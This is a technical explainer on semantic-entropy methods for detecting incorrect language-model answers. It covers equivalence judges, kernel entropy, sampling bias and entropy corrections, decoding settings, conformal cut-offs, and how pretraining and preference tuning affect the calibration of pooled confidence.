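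Training worked best when the incorrect answers came from the same question as the correct ones, giving the best score a mean AUROC of 0.759. Such answers usually share the correct ones' topic and much of their wording, so the encoder can separate them only by the fact that answers the question. The AUROC fell to 0.705 with incorrect answers from other questions and to 0.650 with only pairs of correct answers, which was worse than the encoder's 0.679 before training. Attaching the question mattered less, since leaving it out lowered the AUROC only to 0.742.

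Hoche and colleagues then used the trained judge in existing uncertainty scores. They tested three models that answer text questions and three that answer questions about images, all with at most about 8 billion parameters, on three datasets each. None of these models or datasets was used to train the judge. The trained judge improved the AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons, which covered seven scores on 18 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the six exceptions came from a score that uses the token probabilities of a single answer and doesn't pool. The best mean AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best score with a standard judge. The trained judge took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question, about 30 times as fast as the entailment model.

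The improvement is large partly because the entailment model did so badly here. With that model as the judge, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on WebQuestions, which is no better than chance, and 0.46 for Phi-3.5-mini on TriviaQA. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, semantic entropy with an entailment model averaged 0.80 over five datasets for the closely related Phi-3-mini. The difference is likely due in part to answer length. Phi-3-mini had to answer as briefly as possible, while Hoche and colleagues put no limit on length, so a short answer and a long one with extra details often ended up in different groups. The gain from a trained judge may be much smaller for brief answers. Hoche and colleagues also didn't try a prompted language model as a judge, which might have come closer to the trained judge.

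The training method also never compares two incorrect answers, so it is unclear how well the judge handles them. Hoche and colleagues show that their judge gives a similarity of 0.98 to "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France", so it can match two wrong answers that agree. But these sentences share almost all their words. A harder test would be whether it separates "Madrid" from "Rome". If it tended to group different wrong answers together, it would hide confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. The higher AUROC suggests this doesn't happen often.

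### How much detail should count

Even a perfect entailment model would make some errors. When one answer is more specific than another, whether they should count as the same depends on what the user needs to know. The table shows the labels a perfect model should give, assuming that "about 15 pages" is true of a report with exactly 15.

| First answer | Second answer | First entails second? | Second entails first? | Verdict of the two-way test |
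| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "15 pages" | "fifteen pages" | Yes | Yes | Same |
| "1 October 1998" | "1998" | Yes | No | Different |
| "15 pages" | "about 15 pages" | Yes | No | Different |
| "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" | "Charles Darwin" | Yes | No | Different |
| "15 pages" | "14 pages" | No, contradicts it | No, contradicts it | Different |

The second row is the BSkyB case from earlier, where semantic entropy raised a false alarm and string entropy did not. The judge applied the two-way test correctly, but the test was too strict for that question.

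For short claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They introduced it because DeBERTa missed more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. The looser rule would merge the answers in the first four rows of the table but keep "15 pages" separate from "14 pages".

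The looser rule causes a problem when an answer adds a claim. Suppose one sample is "Charles Darwin" and another is "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1895". The date is wrong, but the short answer doesn't contradict it, so the two samples go into the same group. The group's high probability is good evidence that the model would name Darwin again, but it isn't evidence about the date. Hoche and colleagues' judge has the same weakness, because it was trained to treat all correct answers as equivalent, including those with extra details. If a system shows a user the longer answer, it should show the confidence score only for the part that answers the question, or check the date separately.

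A prompted language model is more flexible because the prompt can specify how much detail matters. For the BSkyB question, the prompt could treat two dates in the same year as the same answer. For the printer in the earlier example, "about 15 pages" may not be precise enough, so the prompt could set a stricter standard.

### When the order of the answers matters

Real entailment is transitive (if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C), so a perfect judge using the two-way test always produces consistent groups. The order of the samples can matter only if the judge makes mistakes or uses a looser rule, as it did in the earlier example with "about 15 pages". Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that their judge sometimes accepted pairs that were not quite equivalent, but found no noticeable problem when they looked through its output.

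The looser rule can cause a serious one. Suppose ten samples answer a question about a launch date: "1 October 1998" four times, "1998" three times and "5 March 1998" three times. Each full date entails "1998", but the two full dates contradict each other. Because "1998" joins the oldest group that accepts it, the result depends on which answer comes first:

| First sample | Chance of coming first | Groups | Entropy (nats) | Full date in the largest group |
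| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1 October 1998" | 40% | 7 and 3 | 0.61 | 1 October |
| "5 March 1998" | 30% | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 5 March |
| "1998" | 30% | 10 | 0 | Both |

The same ten samples can therefore make the model look certain or very unsure, and change which date has the most support. The strict test would give three groups regardless of order, with an entropy of 1.09 nats.

Comparing each new answer with every member of a group, instead of only the first, would fix the worst case. The group that starts with "1998" could then include one of the full dates but not both, so the entropy would never fall to zero. The entropy would still depend on which full date came first, at either 0.61 or 0.67, and the program would need to make more comparisons.

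### Graded similarity instead of groups

Another way to avoid the problem is not to form groups at all. Kernel Language Entropy, the graded method from the earlier BSkyB calculation, takes this approach. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, define it for any symmetric matrix $K$ with one row and one column for each answer, no negative eigenvalues, and diagonal entries that sum to 1. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then also sum to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

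$$H(K) = -\operatorname{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

To reproduce ordinary semantic entropy, each group has to form a block of equal entries. For the answers "15 pages", "fifteen pages" and "20 pages", the matrix is

$$K = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give an entropy of 0.64 nats, the same as putting two answers in one group and the third in another. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any grouping there is a matrix with the same entropy. Each group becomes a block whose only non-zero eigenvalue is the group's probability.

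The matrix they recommend also uses partial relations. An entailment model labels each pair of answers in both directions. Every "entailment" label adds 1 to the weight of the link between the two answers, "neutral" adds 0.5, and "contradiction" adds nothing. The weights form a matrix $W$. A second matrix, $D$, has the total weight of each answer's links on its diagonal, and the difference $L = D - W$ is the graph Laplacian. The final matrix is the heat kernel,

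$$K = e^{-tL}$$

rescaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. The name comes from the equation for the flow of heat. If one answer starts out hot and heat flows along the links for a time $t$, the entries of $K$ before rescaling show how much heat reaches each of the other answers. More heat passes between closely related answers, which makes the rows of the matrix more alike and lowers the entropy.

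For two answers with a link of weight $w$, the eigenvalues before rescaling are 1 and $e^{-2tw}$, so the entropy is easy to calculate:

| Labels in the two directions | Weight $w$ | Entropy at $t = 0.3$ | Entropy at $t = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment, entailment | 2 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Entailment, neutral | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Neutral, neutral | 1 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Contradiction, contradiction | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

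"1 October 1998" and "1998" fall in the second row, close to a paraphrase and well below a contradiction. But even two perfectly equivalent answers have an entropy above zero, especially at $t = 0.3$, the value that Hoche and colleagues used. This entropy is therefore useful for ranking questions but harder to interpret than semantic entropy, where zero means that every sample gave the same answer.

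Nikitin and colleagues compared the method with semantic entropy on 60 combinations of model and dataset. Both methods used the same DeBERTa model as the judge, so the comparison isolates the effect of the formula. The heat kernel did better overall. For the two largest models, it raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 0.70 to 0.79 (Llama 2 70B Chat) and from 0.75 to 0.79 (Falcon 40B Instruct).

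The results in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* are less favourable. With brief answers from six models, the heat kernel did no better than count-only semantic entropy for any of them. Brief answers probably have fewer partial relations for a graded measure to use. The paper proposes a simpler graded score, based on nearest-neighbour estimates of entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

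Here $f$ is the similarity of two answers and $\tau$ is a scale factor. For each answer, the formula adds up its exponentiated similarities to all the answers, including itself, and takes the logarithm. A small $\tau$ gives the closest answers most of the weight, so one strange sample has little influence on the others. The formula reproduces count-only semantic entropy if every pair in the same group has a similarity of $\tau \ln(1/n)$ and every other pair has a similarity of minus infinity.

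The new score raised the average AUROC by 0.01 to 0.04 over count-only semantic entropy, depending on the model. But it measured similarity with Rouge-L, the word-overlap score described earlier, which can't recognise paraphrases. Rouge-L gives "15 pages" a similarity of 0.5 to both "fifteen pages" and "20 pages". With $\tau = 1$, two samples of "15 pages" plus either of those answers therefore score −1.90, while three identical answers score −2.10.

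The measure beat semantic entropy despite this flaw, possibly because the paper also marked answers as correct by their word overlap with the reference. Marking answers this way favours scores that are sensitive to wording, as exact matching did in Kuhn and colleagues' tests.

### Whether the judge or the formula matters more

Hoche and colleagues argue that the judge limits these methods more than the formula does. Their experiment allows a direct comparison, because it combines different judges with the same formulas. These are the mean AUROC values over the 18 combinations of model and dataset:

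| Formula | Standard judge | Trained judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count-only semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Heat-kernel entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues of a cosine-similarity matrix | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The standard judge is the entailment model in the first three rows and the general encoder in the last. Replacing it with the trained judge raised the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.12. Replacing groups with the heat kernel raised the AUROC by about 0.07 with the entailment model and by 0.03 with the trained judge. The judge therefore mattered more, but the formula also made a considerable difference, especially when the judge was poor. When one answer entails the other but not the reverse, a graded formula can keep some information that the strict test discards.

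Much of the remaining advantage of graded formulas may come from not needing a cut-off. The trained judge outputs a similarity, so semantic entropy needs a cut-off above which two answers count as the same. Hoche and colleagues used 0.5 and did not tune it, to avoid fitting the method to the test data. Count-only semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.656 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 0.751 with one of 0.7, close to the heat kernel's 0.756. Someone who has questions with known answers can use them to choose a good cut-off and keep the simpler score, whose groups are easy to inspect.

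The judge seems to matter much less when answers are brief. Raveendran and colleagues replaced the entailment model with an embedding method, which had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the margins were tiny. Over five datasets, its average gain over ordinary semantic entropy was 0.005 for Falcon 7B and 0.003 for Llama 2 7B, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.04. They also tuned the method's thresholds for the highest AUROC on each combination. The models had to answer as briefly as possible, so most paraphrases were probably simple enough for either judge to recognise.

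## How many samples a pooled estimate needs

Even with a perfect equivalence judge, the pooled probability of a meaning class has to be estimated from a sample, usually of about ten answers, because nobody can list all the strings in the class. The model can calculate the probability of any one string, so the pages example, with only four strings, was easy to pool. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write $10^{30}$ different strings of just six tokens, and the strings in a meaning class can have any length.

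### What a small sample misses

If a meaning has probability $p$, the probability that none of $n$ samples expresses it is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$ and ten samples, that is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

| Probability of the meaning | Missed by 5 samples | By 10 | By 20 | By 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
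| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

Rare meanings contribute more to entropy than their probability suggests, because $-\ln p$ is large when $p$ is small. Kuhn and colleagues give this as one reason entropy is hard to estimate by sampling. If a model's answer has one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, and the rare meaning contributes 0.23 of that.

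Small samples therefore underestimate the entropy on average. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, a sample of ten answers with no rare ones gives an entropy of zero, which is 0.33 too low, while a sample with two rare answers gives 0.50, which is 0.18 too high. The count-only entropy averages 0.27 over all possible samples of ten answers and 0.30 over samples of twenty.

Semantic confidence has the opposite bias, because the program takes whichever group happens to be largest. A model split evenly between two answers has a semantic confidence of 0.5, but with ten samples the largest group has an average share of 0.62.

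Chance can also change a decision. Suppose a system answers only if at least 80% of samples agree, and the true pooled probability is 0.7, so it should abstain. It would still answer about 38% of the time with ten samples, but only about 2% of the time with 100.

In practice, researchers use far fewer than 100 samples. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* gives 5 or 10 as typical, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. They judged this by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If every score is too low by a similar amount, the AUROC hardly changes, but a fixed threshold will be in the wrong place.

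Fewer samples are needed when answers are sorted into broader groups, because there are fewer meanings to miss. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses 25 samples to check a single claim, and sorts them by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. With at most three groups, 25 samples are unlikely to miss an important one. But the entropy is zero whether all 25 samples support the claim or all contradict it.

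### Three ways to calculate the entropy

Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 formula, the equal average of $-\ln p$ over the groups, is the one that gave 1.20 nats instead of 0.33 for groups of 0.9 and 0.1. Aichberger and colleagues explain why it is biased. The average would be unbiased if each term came from a random draw, so that the group with probability 0.9 supplied about nine terms in ten:

$$0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.33$$

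Counting each group once gives the rare answer half the weight instead of a tenth. This can reverse a ranking, because a rarer second answer makes the equal average larger:

| Probabilities of two groups | True entropy | Equal average over groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

This formula gives a model that is 99% sure of one answer more than three times the uncertainty of a model evenly split between two, provided the sample includes the rare answer.

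Aichberger and colleagues compared the formula with a properly weighted one on four OPT models. The weighted formula raised the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.027 on TriviaQA and CoQA, about as much as Kuhn and colleagues had gained from pooling. On TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions with full-sentence answers, it raised the AUROC from 0.41–0.51 to 0.78–0.90. That jump is probably not typical. An answer counted as correct only if its similarity to a true reference exceeded its similarity to a false one by at least 0.5, and few answers may have met that threshold.

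The weighted and count-only formulas that Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024 both avoid the equal weighting. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two formulas assign almost the same probabilities to the groups on average, which explains why they usually perform alike. The token probabilities help mainly when a very rare answer is sampled by chance. If an answer with probability 0.001 appears once in ten samples, counting gives it a weight of 0.1, while the weighted formula can give it much less. But neither formula includes meanings absent from the sample, so both tend to underestimate entropy.

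Some programs also rescale the result. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, divides the count-only entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. This doesn't change how the questions rank if every question has the same number of samples.

### Estimating the meanings that did not appear

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. McCabe and colleagues apply their methods to sampled answers. They start from the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, which is the share of the total probability that belongs to meanings already in the sample:

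$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples and $f_1$ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once. When we remove one sample at random, its meaning is missing from the rest only if it appeared once, which happens with probability $f_1/n$. This is a good estimate of the chance that another sample would have a new meaning.

Suppose ten samples contain four meanings, with counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1. Three meanings appear only once, so the estimated coverage is 0.7, and unseen meanings have an estimated total probability of 0.3. Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.7 gives an estimate of 5.7 total meanings. This is probably too low, because the division treats all meanings as equally common, and the unseen ones are likely to be rarer.

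The same coverage can correct the entropy, using a formula by the statisticians Chao and Shen:

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

Multiplying each group's share $\hat p_i$ by the coverage leaves some probability for meanings missing from the sample. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this reduced probability would appear in the sample at least once. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight, to make up for similarly rare ones that did not appear. For counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the plain entropy is 0.94 nats and the corrected entropy is 1.43 nats.

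When every sampled answer has a different meaning, Good–Turing coverage is zero and the estimated number of meanings is infinite. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine this estimate with one computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of entailment probabilities. The eigenvalue estimate equals the number of observed meanings when every probability is 0 or 1, but it can count two partly related answers as, say, 1.3 meanings. The combined method uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the eigenvalue estimate if no meaning appears twice. It then divides the number of observed meanings by the chosen estimate and uses the result as the coverage in Chao and Shen's formula.

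The tests used five models with 3.8 billion to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown, so the probability-weighted entropy of 100 samples served as the reference for each ten-sample estimate. The table shows the range of mean squared errors across the five models. POTATO is a small set of questions with many correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven.

| Dataset | Plain counts | Good–Turing correction | Combined method |
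| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The combined method had the smallest error for every model and dataset. On BioASQ it cut the error by more than half, but its squared error was still 0.69 to 0.83, so a typical estimate is off by almost 0.9 nats. Plain counting does especially badly there because ten samples cannot give an entropy above 2.30 nats, however many different answers the model might produce.

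The correction relies on meanings that appear once, so it increases the error caused by some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing, but the judge fails to match three of them with the others or with each other. The counts are again 7, 1, 1 and 1. The true entropy is zero, plain counting gives 0.94, and the correction raises this to 1.43. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that missed paraphrases can raise the estimate, and they compared several judges with human labels. But they tested the entropy estimates with only one judge, so their results don't show how much a different judge would change the estimates.

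A rare answer that appears early similarly inflates the estimate. If an answer with probability 0.01 turns up once in ten samples, the plain entropy is 0.33 and the corrected entropy is 0.53, while the true value is 0.06. On three POTATO questions, an early rare answer made the estimate for one model about ten times too high.

The more accurate entropy was also better at detecting wrong answers. Among eleven scores, McCabe and colleagues ranked the corrected entropy fourth or fifth and the two usual versions of semantic entropy between seventh and eleventh. The estimated number of meanings ranked higher, between first and fourth. String entropy, which does no pooling, ranked third or fourth, ahead of both usual versions of semantic entropy. The ranks depend on how often one score had a higher AUROC than another, so they don't show how large the differences were.

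### Temperature and decoding

Sampling settings change the distribution that the samples come from. Suppose the answer depends on a single token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At other temperatures, the less likely answer has these probabilities:

| Temperature | Probability of the less likely answer | Missed by ten samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.0007 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 88% |
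| 1 | 0.10 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6% |

Taking more samples at temperature 0.3 improves the estimate of the model's behaviour at 0.3, but is little help in estimating the probabilities at temperature 1. It is therefore surprising that Kuhn and colleagues' scores worked best at 0.5, which they explain as a compromise between variety and accuracy. They also point out that earlier work calculated string entropy at temperature 1, which would have made string entropy look weaker than it was. To compare scores fairly, researchers have to tune the temperature for each one.

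Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. They also excluded unlikely tokens with top-K sampling, which keeps only the K most probable tokens (here 50), and nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a given total (here 0.9). In the single-token example, the first answer already reaches 0.9, so nucleus sampling would remove the second. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tuning these settings, since too much variety inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistency.

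Tuning may not be enough for some models. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), instruction-trained models can give nearly the same answer every time even when they are uncertain, so the entropy is close to zero. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more. That might make errors easier to detect, but the samples would then describe the retrained model, not the original.

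Other decoding methods can raise the entropy without any change in the model's uncertainty. In a small study of Llama 3.1 8B, *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) compared ordinary sampling with a branching method that starts answers from ten different first tokens. On 500 SQuAD questions, branching raised the average number of meanings from 1.86 to 5.07 and the semantic entropy from 0.41 to 1.53. But each first token gets one branch, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.001, so the share of branches that give an answer no longer estimates that answer's probability.

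Speculative sampling avoids this problem in theory. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them according to a rule that leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. On 500 news summaries, Foodeei and colleagues measured a semantic entropy of 1.10 with speculative sampling and 1.01 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Searching for different meanings

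Ordinary sampling often wastes effort by producing the same answer again. Aichberger and colleagues' method, SDLG, looks for answers with a different meaning and then corrects for having looked. It works in four steps:

1. Generate one answer, such as "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity".
2. Use an entailment model to find which words matter most to the meaning and which replacements would change it. Replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the claim.
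3. Choose a replacement that would change the meaning and that the language model also considers fairly probable.
4. Keep the text before the replaced token, insert the replacement, and let the model write the rest.

Counting these answers equally would exaggerate the uncertainty, as it does with branching. SDLG instead weights each new answer by the probability the model gave to the forced token. If the model would have written "20" in that position 34% of the time, the answer gets a weight of 0.34. The derivation assumes that, given the text so far, the method would always have replaced the token in that position. The paper calls this a strong assumption, so the weights are approximate.

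On CoQA, ten SDLG answers contained 74% more meanings than ten ordinary samples, but the extra meanings barely changed the AUROC on short answers. When both methods used the properly weighted formula, SDLG gained 0.005 to 0.009 on TriviaQA, and the change on CoQA ranged from -0.005 to +0.002. Most of SDLG's advantage over the original semantic entropy on these datasets therefore came from correcting the formula. The gain on TruthfulQA was larger, at 0.06 to 0.10, which might mean that the search is more useful for full sentences.

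SDLG also reuses the beginning of the first answer, which cut computation by 15% to 33% compared with ordinary sampling. But it requires token probabilities and the ability to force a token, so it can't be used with GPT-6 Astra.

### The cost of sampling, and conformal cut-offs

Ten samples require ten extra generations if the system produces its final answer separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did. The added delay can be less than ten times that of one answer, because hardware can generate several answers at once. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, measured 0.86 seconds for one answer from Llama 3 8B and 4.21 seconds for ten. Grouping and scoring the answers took another 1.26 seconds, which brought the total to 6.4 times the delay for one answer.

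Combining agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence may be the easiest way to reduce the number of samples. It let Del and colleagues use two instead of eight. This matters most for reasoning models, where every extra sample means another long chain of reasoning.

Karimi and colleagues mainly aim to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. Their method samples ten answers at temperature 0.3, groups them by the similarity of their vectors, and calculates an entropy. It then raises the score if the largest group is small or loosely packed. On TriviaQA, this adjustment increased the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

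The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, described earlier for multiple-choice questions. The program takes the calibration questions that the model answered correctly and sets the cut-off so that a share $1-\alpha$ of them pass. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90% of new questions that the model answers correctly should pass, if they resemble the calibration questions. The experiments used 1,200 calibration questions per dataset, which required generating 12,000 answers before the system could be used.

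According to the paper's abstract, the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit, but the theorem doesn't imply this. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and repeats the same wrong answer every time on the other 500. A cut-off that accepts 450 of the correct answers could also accept all 500 wrong ones, giving an error rate of 53%.

The measured error rates were below $\alpha$, at 4.4%, 8.8% and 17.8% for $\alpha$ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. But the share of questions accepted rose from 55% to 89% as $\alpha$ increased. Under the stated rule it should have fallen, because a larger $\alpha$ means a stricter cut-off. Either the experiments used a different rule or some of the figures are wrong, so the results are weak evidence that the method controls errors.

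## Whether pooled confidence matches the rate of correct answers

A pooled score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, which matters when a system relies on a fixed threshold. The earlier threshold of 0.8 applies to a task where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. If a model's semantic confidence is 0.9 on questions that it gets right only 70% of the time, the system will answer them and lose an average of half a point on each.

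Wording can harm calibration more than ranking. If semantic confidence matched a model's accuracy and wording halved every single-string score, the AUROC would not change, but each score would be half the actual accuracy.

### Estimating calibration for free text

Kuhn and colleagues called calibration measures such as the Brier score intractable for free text because computing them requires the total probability of all the wordings of the correct answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

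But the share of samples in a meaning class estimates that total, even if most of the possible wordings never appear. For a class with a probability of 0.66, the share among 50 samples is typically off by about 0.07. (Picking the largest class adds a small upward bias, as the previous section explained.)

The method also needs a function that assigns every sampled string to a class. For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues use a language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, in two stages. It first reduces each response to a short standard form, with numbers in digits and abbreviations written out. It then judges whether two short answers agree, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" go in the same class. For most of the mathematics tests, a program extracts the final answer and compares the strings directly. The model being tested counts as correct if the reference answer belongs to the largest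 class.

Good calibration is not evidence that the function groups answers well. A function that put every possible answer to a question in one class would always give a confidence of 1. The reference answer would be in that class too, so accuracy would be 100% and calibration perfect.

### How training could produce calibration

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, reduces the model's log loss. For a question with a known answer, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the exact string of that answer. The loss is computed without reference to meaning, but Nakkiran and colleagues show that a model with poorly calibrated semantic confidence could always reduce it in a simple way.

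In their example, a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. The model could improve by making every string in its largest class less probable. Multiplying those strings' probabilities by 0.64 lowers the class from 0.70 to 0.45. The other classes still have 0.30, so dividing by the new total of 0.75 gives 0.6 for the largest class and 0.4 for the rest.

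On the 60% of questions where the largest class is right, the correct string is now less probable, and the loss rises by $\ln(0.7/0.6)$, or 0.154 nats. On the other 40%, the correct string is more probable, and the loss falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.288 nats. Averaged over all questions, the loss falls by 0.023 nats. The probability of every wording within a class changes by the same factor, so the model would change how often it gives each answer but not how it phrases it.

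The same calculation works for any confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. If the model multiplies the probabilities in its largest class by $e^w$ and rescales, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta(w) = \ln\!\big(c\,e^{w} + 1 - c\big) - a\,w$$

The slope of this function at $w = 0$ is $c - a$, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in $w$ in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no value of $w$ lowers the loss.

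The theorem extends this to all levels of confidence at once by allowing a different $w$, between −1 and 1, for each level, such as one for questions with a confidence of 0.7 and another for those with 0.9. A model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such reweighting lowers its average loss. The proof works for any way of grouping strings. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss.

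However, the possible improvement shrinks with the square of the error. In the example, an error of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.023 nats per question, but an error of 0.01 would raise it by only about 0.0002. Training therefore pushes the model to correct large calibration errors but puts almost no pressure on small ones.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem doesn't establish that any real model is calibrated. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps, which they support with partial proofs and experiments.

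One assumption is that if a model could easily learn a reweighting that would lower the loss, it has probably already learned it during pretraining. Błasiok and colleagues proved a related result for simpler networks, but nobody has proved it for language models.

The other step concerns when the reweighting is easy to learn. A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues show that it would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

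$$1 + (e^{w} - 1)\,g$$

and rescale, where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest class if the model writes that token. Suppose the largest class is 15 pages and the factor $e^w$ is 0.64, as above. The token "15" always leads to that class, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. The token "20" never does, so its factor is 1. If "It" leads to 15 pages half the time, its factor is 0.82.

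The model therefore needs an estimate of $g$ from the first token, before it has chosen a wording. The paper proves that a small circuit could do the rest of the calculation given that estimate. This makes the adjustment easy to represent, but the proof doesn't show that the model would learn it in training.

These steps lead to the paper's main conjecture, which is that a model trained only to predict text should have calibrated semantic confidence if it can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer. The model doesn't need to be able to identify the correct answer.

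Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it could fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. It also covers only the probability of the largest class. Calibrating the probabilities of all the classes would involve far more possible reweightings, too many for the model to learn. Semantic entropy depends on all the classes, so the conjecture does not guarantee that two questions with the same entropy have the same risk of error.

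### Tests on base and instruction-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 650 evaluations, mostly on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only been pretrained, and others were also trained to follow instructions. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions and 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

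The prompts included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a complete sentence or, on the mathematics tests, written reasoning followed by an answer. The example sentences varied in structure so that the models would phrase the same answer in different ways.

| Model | Answer style | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Short answer or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Written reasoning | Underconfident on mathematics |
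| Instruction-trained | Short answer or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-trained | Written reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The best evidence for pooling here is that base models were well calibrated when they wrote full sentences. Varied phrasing spreads a model's probability over many more strings, but the pooled confidence still matched the accuracy about as well as it did for short answers. Calibration also didn't depend much on size, and even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model gets more questions wrong, but it can be calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

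### How post-training changes confidence

Training a base model to be an assistant often uses human preferences. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses, using the same log loss as pretraining. The theorem depends on that loss, so the theory gives a reason to expect calibration after supervised fine-tuning but none after DPO.

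Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The version trained with both had a much larger calibration error than the base version or the one with only supervised fine-tuning. This fits the theory well, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

Instruction-trained models are also overconfident on multiple-choice tests, where there are no paraphrases to group. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. Instruction training and the chat format together raised the average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.22. Training accounted for 0.13 of the increase and the chat format for the rest. The overconfidence of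 instruction-trained models therefore can't be just a side effect of a judge that merges too many answers.

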